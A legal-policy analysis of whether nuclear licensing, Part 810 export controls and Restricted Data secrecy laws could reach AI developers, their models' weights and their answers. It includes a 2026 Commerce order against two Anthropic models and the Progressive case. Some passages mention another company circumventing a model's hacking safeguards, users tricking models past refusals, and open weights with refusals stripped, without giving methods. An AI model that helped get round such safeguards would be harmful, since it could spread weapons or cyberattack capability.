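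## Nuclear licensing, inspection and export authorization

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the federal government much more control over private companies than the electricity laws do. A company needs permission to own enriched uranium or run a reactor, and the government can inspect, fine or shut down a company that breaks the terms. Most of this power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and does not cover AI models. DOE kept a narrower power over nuclear know-how that goes to foreigners, which could cover some of a model's answers.

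### What a nuclear license requires

The Act bars anyone from possessing, transferring, importing or exporting special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) without authorization, and from making, owning or using a reactor without a license. A company must satisfy the regulator before it goes ahead, even if the government has not shown that the company is dangerous. It risks prosecution if it knowingly proceeds without a license.

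This control also applies to privately owned material. Until 1964 the government owned all the special nuclear material in the country. When Congress allowed private ownership that year, it specified that the change did not reduce the government's authority to regulate the material, according to the U.S. Code. The Act's purposes still include controlling the material "whether owned by the Government or others".

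A power company that wants to run a reactor must meet an equivalent of each of the four demands. It has to give the NRC its design, its safety analysis and details of its owners. NRC inspectors work permanently at every operating nuclear power plant. The company must employ armed guards and protect the plant's control computers against cyberattack. It cannot load fuel until the NRC agrees, and afterwards the NRC can suspend or revoke the license. The NRC can also fine the company more than $300,000 per violation for each day the violation continues.

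### What the NRC took and what DOE kept

Critics saw a conflict between the Atomic Energy Commission's jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved civilian licensing and inspection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave the laboratories, weapons work and research to an agency that Congress merged into DOE in 1977. The Secretary of Energy therefore cannot grant, refuse or suspend a commercial reactor license. Even if a court read the Atomic Energy Act's licensing sections to cover AI, the licensing power would belong to the NRC.

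DOE regulates its own nuclear sites under safety rules it writes itself. Under the Act, the department is not a "person" who needs a license, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Beyond the NRC* (2026), and facilities that contractors operate for DOE are also exempt. Since 1988, DOE has been able to fine contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break its nuclear safety rules. An AI company that sold software to a plutonium facility might count as a supplier, but DOE could fine it only for breaking one of those rules. The example company has no such customer.

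DOE has recently applied its exemption to reactors that private companies build. President Trump's Executive Order 14301 of May 2025 set a goal of at least three test reactors achieving a self-sustaining nuclear reaction under DOE's authority by July 4, 2026. DOE chose 11 projects in August 2025. *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that one of the companies, Valar Atomics, started up its reactor in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert on June 18, 2026. It also reports worries that the rush is compromising safety.

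The 1974 law limits which reactors DOE can authorize. The NRC still licenses any reactor that operates as part of an electric utility's system or that demonstrates a design's commercial suitability. Orrick concludes that DOE can authorize reactors only for its own programs, research or missions, with electricity as a by-product. A companion order, Executive Order 14299, directed DOE to identify sites where reactors could serve AI data centers. But lawyers have not settled when selling by-product electricity becomes a reactor's main purpose, which would require the company to get an NRC license.

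### Applying the definitions to an AI company

The Act's definitions put the example company's model outside the licensing sections. The NRC can add to the list of special nuclear materials, but only if the new material can release substantial amounts of atomic energy and the President agrees in writing. Model weights are numbers and cannot release atomic energy. The Act's term for a reactor, "utilization facility", covers equipment that can use special nuclear material in significant quantities, and important parts especially designed for that equipment. The chips that train a language model cannot use special nuclear material and are not especially designed for equipment that can.

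A model could become part of a regulated plant if the operator used it to help run the reactor. The NRC could then examine that use and forbid it. But the duty to comply would fall on the operator, and the NRC could not stop the developer from selling the same model to everyone else.

Suppose instead that the example company built a reactor to power its data center. It would need an NRC license and have federal inspectors on its property. The Act lets the NRC protect the "common defense and security", and a model that can help build weapons seems to threaten both. An official might therefore suggest adding AI conditions to the license.

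Courts have read the licensing power more narrowly. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a Florida man argued that a planned reactor near Miami should have to withstand an attack from Cuba. The court upheld the commission's refusal to require this. It understood "common defense and security" to concern matters such as preventing the loss or diversion of nuclear material and keeping secrets from disloyal people. A year later, in *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, another court agreed that the commission could consider only radiation hazards, not the heated water that a reactor would discharge into the Connecticut River. The answers of a model that runs on a reactor's electricity are even less connected to the reactor than that water, so the regulator could hardly regulate them under the same reading. Congress soon required federal agencies to consider environmental harm,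 and it would probably have to pass a similar law before the NRC could consider harm from AI.

The company could avoid even the ordinary nuclear duties by letting another firm own and run the reactor, and simply buying the power.

### Section 57b and Part 810

DOE's main licensing power over private nuclear business comes from section 57b of the Act, which forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. The rule covers ordinary power reactors because they produce plutonium as they run. The Secretary of Energy can authorize an activity after finding that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must concur, and the Secretary must consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the NRC.

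DOE applies the section through a regulation known as Part 810, which controls technology for certain nuclear activities. DOE's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) lists these activities, including uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing of used fuel, heavy water production, and the development or use of the central parts of a reactor. "Technology" includes technical data and "assistance", such as consulting, training and the use of computer codes. Part 810 does not cover uranium mining, fusion reactors or the ordinary electrical equipment of a power plant. According to DOE's *Nuclear Nexus*, the NRC controls physical exports of nuclear equipment and materials, and Commerce controls exports of goods that have both nuclear and other uses.

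Sharing nuclear technology covered by Part 810 with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship (a "deemed export"), even if both people work in the same US office. A company that operates only in the United States can therefore need authorization to give a foreign employee access to a file. US citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status do not count as foreign nationals.

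The Secretary has given a general authorization for many transfers, so the company does not have to apply for approval. The authorization covers less sensitive technology going to listed countries, such as reactor designs for France or fuel specifications for Japan. As of September 2025, China and India were not on the list in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810*. The company must still report the activity to DOE within 30 days of starting it and have an agreement with the recipient that restricts passing the technology on.

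Transfers not covered by a general authorization need a specific one. These include most transfers to countries not on the general authorization list, and all transfers of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water technology regardless of destination. The company writes to NNSA describing the technology, the recipient and the purpose. An NNSA officer gets a technical review from a DOE laboratory and sends a recommendation to the other departments, which have 30 days to respond. For transfers abroad, the State Department also asks the foreign government for assurances about how it will use the technology, which can take much longer. The Secretary of Energy must then sign the authorization before the company can proceed, and can attach conditions to it.

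DOE can seek a court injunction against a violation, and a person who willfully violates section 57b faces up to 10 years in prison, or life if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In lesser cases, DOE can impose fines itself. Congress first authorized these fines in 2018, and the Secretary signed the necessary rule in December 2022. The maximum fine was $112,131 in 2022 and rises with inflation, according to DOE's *Part 810 Conference* page. A company can appeal a fine to an administrative judge within DOE. The head of NNSA makes the final decision and can reduce the fine but not increase it.

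Part 810 thus has a statute, an official who holds the power, a binding rule and penalties. It applies to any company under US jurisdiction, including one with no nuclear business. The example company could violate it if what it supplies to foreigners counts as nuclear technology.

### When an AI model gives nuclear help to foreigners

The clearest case for requiring authorization would be a reactor manufacturer that trained a specialist model on its confidential designs and gave engineers in an unlisted country access to it. The engineers would get non-public reactor data and technical help using it. A human consultant would need authorization to provide the same service, and DOE could easily argue that the manufacturer does too.

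An American engineer might paste controlled reactor drawings into a conversation with a general-purpose AI service. If the AI company let its foreign employees read stored conversations, showing them the drawings could count as a deemed export, even though the model added no technical information. The company could prevent this with normal access controls.

Part 810's application is much less clear when the example company's public chatbot answers a foreigner's question about enrichment. The regulation exempts publicly available information, which DOE defines as information generally accessible to the public without restriction. It therefore does not cover a model repeating a published textbook. Most of what a general-purpose model learned about nuclear physics came from such text.

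But besides repeating public information, a good model can combine scattered facts, do calculations and fit a design to a user's equipment. In its *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, DOE warns a company planning seminars for a foreign customer that non-public analysis of public information "may be subject to Part 810". This warning is DOE's best support for regulating a chatbot. An American consultant who used only library books to design a centrifuge plant for a foreign client would still give the client valuable assistance that no library holds. A model could do the same, and as models improve at original engineering, fewer of their useful answers will simply restate published work.

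The company could respond that its answers are themselves public, since anyone can open an account and ask. DOE's guidance partly supports this argument. Under the guidance, information is non-public if people can get it only from the seller and may not share it without permission, and AI companies usually let users share answers. But if the company had trained the model to refuse detailed enrichment questions, its claim to the exemption would be weaker, because it would struggle to argue that an answer obtained by tricking the model was available to everyone without restriction.

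Publishing the weights might strengthen that claim, because Part 810 also exempts already published technology. That would be perverse, since anyone could then run the model with its refusals removed. DOE could reply that a company cannot escape the rule by making an unauthorized transfer to everyone at once. DOE's guidance exempts an unpublished academic paper only if its public release has been "appropriately authorized", but does not explain whose approval counts.

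The company also has a strong argument from the text of section 57b, which covers taking part in the production of special nuclear material abroad. A company that answers millions of people's questions on every subject does not obviously take part in a foreign enrichment program because one user asked about centrifuges, particularly if that user was a student who had no uranium. DOE would point to the word "indirectly" and to its long practice of controlling access to technology before anyone builds anything with it. DOE has also rejected any minimum percentage for coverage, so the company could not rely on nuclear text being a tiny share of its model's training data. DOE would instead consider facts such as the technology's importance to producing special nuclear material and who would use it.

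DOE does not appear to have had chatbots in mind when it wrote the reporting rules. If answering a French user's question about reactor design counted as a generally authorized transfer, the company would have to report the user's name, address and citizenship, and have an agreement restricting what the user could do with the answer. A reactor vendor with a few foreign customers can do this, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users would have to check every user's nationality or stop giving such answers.

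DOE does not appear to have said publicly how Part 810 applies to AI models. Its 2016 guidance came before today's chatbots, and its current program page does not mention AI. A company can ask NNSA whether a planned activity needs authorization and normally gets an answer within 30 days. However, only a written interpretation from DOE's general counsel binds the department, unless the Secretary authorizes otherwise. Based on the published text, DOE has a good case for controlling specialist models that contain confidential reactor data, an arguable case for controlling original, detailed design help from a general-purpose model, and no case for controlling textbook physics. Classified weapons information comes under other sections of the Act, and a Part 810 authorization cannot permit its release.

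### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different export law to restrict entire general-purpose models. The Congressional Research Service described this suspension without naming a statute. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

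Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 to selected users with some of those safeguards removed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, recounts that the dispute began when another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

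The order required a license for foreigners and did not mention American users, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both released models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking account holders would not have been enough, because many businesses connect a model to their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned such businesses that their foreign employees might be using the restricted models indirectly.

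Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control exports of civilian technology with military uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had often used these notices, called "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without public comment.

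This tool had not been used on an AI model before, and lawyers disagreed about whether doing so was lawful. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought export law would most easily cover the weights, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive them. He also suggested that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. DOE would make a similar argument about answers on enrichment. But Lutnick's letter covered all access to two named models, whatever the user asked.

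Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical that access to a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce explained in its 2016 rule that a theoretical chance of access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce might respond that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay compares this to reverse engineering a program, which is also possible, yet Commerce does not treat sharing the program's machine-readable form with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

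Commerce had also weakened its own position by telling companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

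Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he said an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licenses. DOE would therefore have reviewed any license application from Anthropic, but it had no formal role in the decision to require a license.

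The order ended before a court could settle any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Three days later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised to give the government future frontier models for testing before release. Commerce therefore got something close to two of the four demands, pre-release access and a temporary withdrawal, without having to defend its reading of the law.

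Commerce has since regulated remote access to computing in a more conventional way, by controlling chip exports. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the controlled export is the chips, the rule does not settle whether using an AI model counts as an export.

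### What DOE could do with its own export power

Like Commerce's export controls, DOE's require permission before a transfer, cover transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States, exempt published information and carry criminal penalties. DOE would not need to send an "is informed" letter, because Part 810 already applies to everyone. Its general counsel could put AI companies on notice by issuing a written interpretation that detailed enrichment help from a chatbot is controlled technology. DOE needs the State Department's agreement to authorize a transfer, but not to withhold authorization, so the State Department's role would not protect the companies.

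The main difference is that DOE can control only nuclear technology, so a model's ability to hack computers or help design a virus would be irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls*, Commerce's regulations exclude nuclear technology that DOE controls. Fable's hacking abilities were therefore a matter for Commerce, and DOE could not have issued the June order under Part 810.

A company could also comply with DOE's rule without withdrawing its model. Lutnick's order named whole products, so Anthropic could not satisfy it by blocking certain questions. If DOE objected to help with enrichment, the example company could block those answers for everyone, or provide them only to users whose status it had checked, and keep offering the rest of the service worldwide. This might not satisfy DOE if users could easily get around the block. The department could then ask a court for an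 injunction, but the company would argue that any injunction should cover only the nuclear answers.

Companies could also challenge DOE in court more easily than they could challenge Commerce. Congress exempted actions under the 2018 export law from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court, which leaves companies with narrower arguments, such as that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority. The Atomic Energy Act applies those procedures to actions under it, so a company could ask a court to decide whether DOE had read Part 810 reasonably and explained why it was regulating a chatbot as it would a nuclear consultant.

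Part 810 could therefore let DOE make several of the four demands in limited form. The department could require reports about nuclear transfers, and it can demand additional information at any time from a company operating under an authorization. It could also make a specific authorization depend on security measures for the controlled technology. DOE would have no right under Part 810 to run the model, and the example company would need no authorization if it blocked the controlled answers. DOE could not delay the model's release to Americans, because the regulation does not cover sharing nuclear technology among US citizens and permanent residents inside the country.

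## Control of nuclear weapons information in AI models

Part 810 lets an American company share nuclear technology with other Americans, but another part of the Atomic Energy Act restricts that sharing when the information is a nuclear weapons secret, which the Act calls Restricted Data. The restriction covers everyone in the country, including people who never worked for the government and figured out the secret on their own. This gives DOE its strongest claim to authority over an AI company with no DOE contract, because such a company might break the law by publishing a model or answering a question.

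### What counts as Restricted Data

Congress created the Restricted Data category in 1946. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of that year continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information after a civilian commission took over from the Army. The current definition, in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers "all data concerning design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on the production of special nuclear material and its use to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category.

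Read literally, the definition would make much of what universities teach about reactors secret. DOE narrows it through Part 1045, a regulation set out in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). DOE classifies new information only if it fits the definition and its release would reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Under the regulation, DOE presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are classified. Officials must also consider whether experts already know the information, and they cannot classify it if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

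### Secret from the moment it exists

Most national security information becomes classified only when an official decides that it needs protection, and the executive order that governs it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, data that fits the definition of Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, until the government removes it from that category. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that it would cover an undergraduate's discovery. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, and write that the government classified his work.

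DOE's regulation makes classification less automatic when the information comes from a private person without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify such information, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details.

DOE could argue that the signature confirms a status the information already had. A company could reply that, under the regulation, DOE "may classify" private information, which implies that the information was not already classified. DOE's position would be stronger if a model's output contained a fact that DOE already keeps secret in its own files, since there would be nothing new to classify. The regulation does not expressly address that case.

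Only the government can declassify Restricted Data, and DOE makes that decision for most of it. For data on the military use of weapons, DOE and the Defense Department decide together, and the President settles any disagreement, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Leaked data remains classified. Part 1045 also forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that something in print is secret or technically accurate, so an AI company that finds an alarming document on the internet cannot get an informal opinion on it from a weapons scientist.

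Part 1045 also lets DOE classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal classified information or add enough value to justify classification. A model's answer could therefore be classified even if every fact in it is unclassified.

### The crimes and who can enforce them

The U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone to communicate Restricted Data with a sufficiently guilty state of mind, even if the person obtained it lawfully. A separate crime covers acquiring it. A lesser offense applies only to people with certain ties to the government, according to Justia (2014).

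| Conduct | Who can commit the crime | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either of those ends | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
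| Giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Current and former federal employees, military personnel, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

The lesser offense does not cover the example company, which has no federal contract or nuclear license. It could cover many real developers, because it applies to contractors of any federal agency. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that OpenAI had deals with the Treasury Department and NASA. To convict a contractor, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone expected harm to the country, though the fine is trivial for a frontier developer.

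DOE cannot bring any of these cases itself. The FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Act, and only the Attorney General can start a court action, according to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2271*. Under FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2280*, if DOE judges that someone is about to violate the Act or a regulation issued under it, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction forbidding the violation or ordering compliance. DOE would need this kind of advance power to keep a dangerous model from public release.

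Prosecutors rarely use the secrecy crimes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that a public trial can confirm or reveal more secrets, so agencies often prefer to discipline the leaker. Even when a case involves Restricted Data, prosecutors often use the espionage laws instead, as they did in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, who had passed documents containing nuclear weapons data to an Israeli agent.

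### Unclassified controlled nuclear information

A less sensitive category covers information that is not secret but could still help a thief, a saboteur or an illegal weapons program. According to PolicyRisk, Congress created this category in section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, which DOE carries out through 10 CFR Part 1017. The category includes security plans for defense nuclear sites, some designs of facilities at those sites, and certain declassified weapons information. The Secretary can fine someone for unauthorized disclosure without going through the Justice Department.

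Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is not a more convenient substitute for Restricted Data, because it does not cover the same people and information. Part 1017 applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A security plan for a weapons plant would qualify, and a developer that received one and published it in a training dataset could face a fine. Part 1017 would not cover an original analysis by a private company's model, even if the analysis could help a saboteur.

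### United States v. Progressive

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is the only case in which the government has sued to stop a private publisher from revealing Restricted Data that the publisher had put together itself. The trial judge, Robert Warren, set out the facts in his opinion.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy was ineffective and kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to DOE and asked it to check the technical accuracy. DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data.

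DOE's general counsel telephoned the editors on March 1 and asked them not to publish. The next day the assistant secretary met them and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused on March 7 and said it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. Justice Department lawyers sued the following day, and Warren issued a temporary order on March 9.

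The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that he had combined concepts that nobody had published together before. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, supported the government in a sworn statement. Warren read the competing statements and found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public literature. He also thought that Morland had added something to the public facts by skillfully choosing and connecting them.

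Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a set of instructions that anyone could follow. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," since a country also needs a large industry and skilled scientists.

The magazine's main constitutional defense was the rule against prior restraints, government orders that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the history described old events, the government had given no convincing account of the harm, and no statute had specifically forbidden publication. Here the Atomic Energy Act forbade anyone to "communicate" Restricted Data, which he read to include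 printing it in a magazine. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, but they did not agree to it. On March 26, he issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial. It covered any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*. In June, he refused to lift it even though a researcher had found relevant weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had mistakenly put them.

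That September, while an appeal was pending, another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Because the case became moot, no higher court decided whether Warren was right, and his opinion does not bind other judges. It remains unclear whether Congress can make secret what a private person works out from public sources, and how much harm the government must prove. Mark and Scher cite the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case, under which publication must "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren formally found that it would, but most of his reasoning concerned how the article could help an unnamed country later, so a stricter judge could accept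 all his facts and still refuse the injunction.

### Training data

The example company trained its model on text mostly from the internet. Almost all the nuclear material in it is unclassified, but a few documents might contain Restricted Data, which stays classified even after it leaks. The company probably committed no crime by collecting these documents, because the acquisition offense requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a company that automatically copies millions of web pages has no such intent.

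DOE would have a stronger case if the company planned to publish or sell the collection. The department could tell the company which files contained secrets and ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction against distributing them. After such a warning, the company would struggle to deny that it had reason to believe the data was dangerous. But the warning would confirm which documents were secret, so DOE might prefer to remove the originals quietly or leave them alone.

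DOE would have a harder time making the company delete its own copy, because the secrecy crimes in the Atomic Energy Act cover communicating and acquiring data, not merely having it. The Act lets DOE set security rules for Restricted Data that someone receives through an activity authorized under the Act, such as licensed nuclear work, but a company that finds a leaked document on a public website did not receive it that way.

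### Model weights

It is harder to say whether weights themselves can be Restricted Data. The criminal provisions cover documents, instruments and "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", and Part 1045 covers electronic material in any form that "contains or reveals" secrets. Compressing a secret document doesn't make it public, even though no one can read the compressed file without software. The same reasoning could apply to weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read as a weapon design.

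Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. They distinguish between a model whose weights the company publishes and one it offers only as a service. If the company keeps the weights and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. Someone who downloads the weights can usually remove such safeguards, so publishing the weights would be more like publishing the secret itself.

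The company could object that this treats an ability as if it were a document. A physicist's knowledge does not become classified just because the physicist could use it to work out a weapon design. The objection is stronger for a model that would have to solve a problem from general physics than for one that has memorized a leaked report. The company could also argue that the user creates the secret by asking the right questions, running the calculations and correcting the mistakes. But the *Progressive* opinion treated the synthesis of public facts as part of the danger, and if a model does most of that synthesis itself, the user's contribution may be too small to matter.

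If the company planned to publish the weights, DOE could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction before release. To get one based on the crime of communicating Restricted Data, the government would have to show that the model was likely to reveal such data and that the company had reason to believe someone would use the data against the United States or to a foreign nation's advantage. A credible test result that DOE had shared with the company would help show both.

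Publishing weights might receive less constitutional protection than Morland's article. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they instruct a machine rather than express ideas to people. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein persuaded an appeals court that the government's licensing of human-readable encryption code restrained his speech, but the court did not extend that protection to object code. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 case in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, and the court let the prosecution proceed.

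But they stress that the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech, and they advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects it. They also conclude that officials would need new legislation to create a general system for approving AI models before release. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, not as a law that already covers it.

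Part 1045 gives DOE another possible argument, which could support notification and delay as well as an injunction. Anyone who generates or possesses material that "potentially contains" Restricted Data must have DOE review it before releasing it to the public. The regulation expressly applies to private companies as well as agencies. If a company's own tests suggested that its model's weights might reveal weapons secrets, DOE could argue that the company had to submit the model and wait. Until the review, the company would also have to protect the material as if it were classified, which would amount to a security requirement.

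This argument could support three or even all four of DOE's demands, but only for a model that might contain weapons secrets, and it has several weaknesses. The company, not DOE, would first have to decide whether its model potentially contained Restricted Data. The regulation mainly provides for administrative sanctions such as reprimands and dismissal, which have no effect on a company that does not work for the government. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the regulation, but the company would argue that the review is an unconstitutional licensing system for speech. Mark and Scher explain that such systems need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify a refusal. The paragraph that requires this review sets no deadline. DOE would also have to explain why a rule written for documents should cover a general-purpose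 product from a company whose employees mostly lack security clearances.

### A model's answers

The Act most clearly covers an answer that states a weapons secret in ordinary language. When the company's service sends that answer to a customer, it communicates the secret to an "individual or person", whether or not the customer is American. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that this would violate the Act even if the model had combined only public sources.

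Proving the company's state of mind is the main obstacle to a prosecution. The company did not write the answer, may not know that it exists, and usually does not know how the customer plans to use it. Zhang and Henderson respond that Warren inferred the editors' "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the information. They suggest a court could do the same for an AI company, particularly one that has publicly warned that its models may help people build weapons. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing such risks.

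That would stretch Warren's reasoning a long way. DOE had examined Morland's complete article and told the editors in person that publication would help foreign nations. A company could not learn from a general warning about future models that one of today's answers contains a secret. Prosecutors would also have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas Warren had to find only that the government was likely to win. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read similar words in the espionage law to require bad faith. A company that tried to block dangerous answers and failed would have a good defense.

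The defense would weaken once DOE told the company that its model was revealing Restricted Data. If the company then left the service unchanged, it would be in much the same position as The Progressive's editors in March 1979. A written notice from the Secretary is therefore probably DOE's most effective tool. It could influence the company even if DOE never asked the Attorney General to sue, because the company's executives would have to consider the risk of prison.

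An injunction against a model's answers would still raise difficult free speech issues. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect much of what people write with a language model as their own speech, and note that listeners also have a right to receive information. Some answers could still be unlawful, but the government would probably have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers test to block one in advance.

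The court would also have to tell the company what to block. In 1979, a court could restrict marked passages in a single manuscript. A chatbot can express the same idea in many ways, and a precise list of forbidden ideas would contain the secrets. DOE could give the list to company employees with security clearances or build a filter for the company, but either would require the company's cooperation. A broad order to block all questions about nuclear physics would be easier to follow but much harder to defend legally.

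### Results of government tests

The government controls the results when its own experts test a model. If a weapons scientist records which of a model's answers are correct, the record may be more sensitive than the answers, because it separates the secrets from the mistakes. DOE's usual classification officials can decide whether the record is Restricted Data, whereas the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally make that decision for information generated privately. DOE also doesn't need the Justice Department's permission to withhold the record.

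The company may then learn that its model failed a test without learning which answers caused the problem. To receive the details, its employees would need clearances and a legal basis for access. DOE issues businesses permits for access to Restricted Data, but according to the eCFR, these cover data on civil uses of atomic energy, not weapons. DOE can instead give the company an unclassified summary or a general warning.

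If the company knowingly received secret test results, it could commit a crime by passing them on with reason to believe that someone would use them to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. If it had become a federal contractor to take part in the testing, prosecutors could charge it with a lesser offense that does not require any expectation of harm. The Attorney General would still have to bring the case or seek an injunction against publication.

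Results from the company's own tests are private information, so if they revealed something new, DOE would need a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify them. Classification could then keep the public from learning the details of a serious safety problem. A report that reproduced the model's answers might reveal a weapon design, though a general statement that the model had failed a test on nuclear weapons information probably would not.

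### Forbidding disclosure and compelling a test

DOE would often have to test a model to know whether it reveals nuclear weapons secrets. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government forbid the disclosure but does not expressly let it order a test. In 1979 DOE could examine The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb because the magazine had sent it a copy. A company planning to publish a model's weights can decline to send them to DOE, unless the company falls under the review requirement in 10 CFR Part 1045. Without access to the model, DOE may have too little evidence to get an injunction.

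Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Secretary could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs. The Act allows subpoenas for testimony and documents in investigations that help DOE enforce it. DOE could use this power to demand the company's existing reports from testing its model on nuclear topics, records of the model's dangerous answers, and the names of people who know about them. If the company refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Such subpoenas would give DOE a limited form of notification before a model's release.

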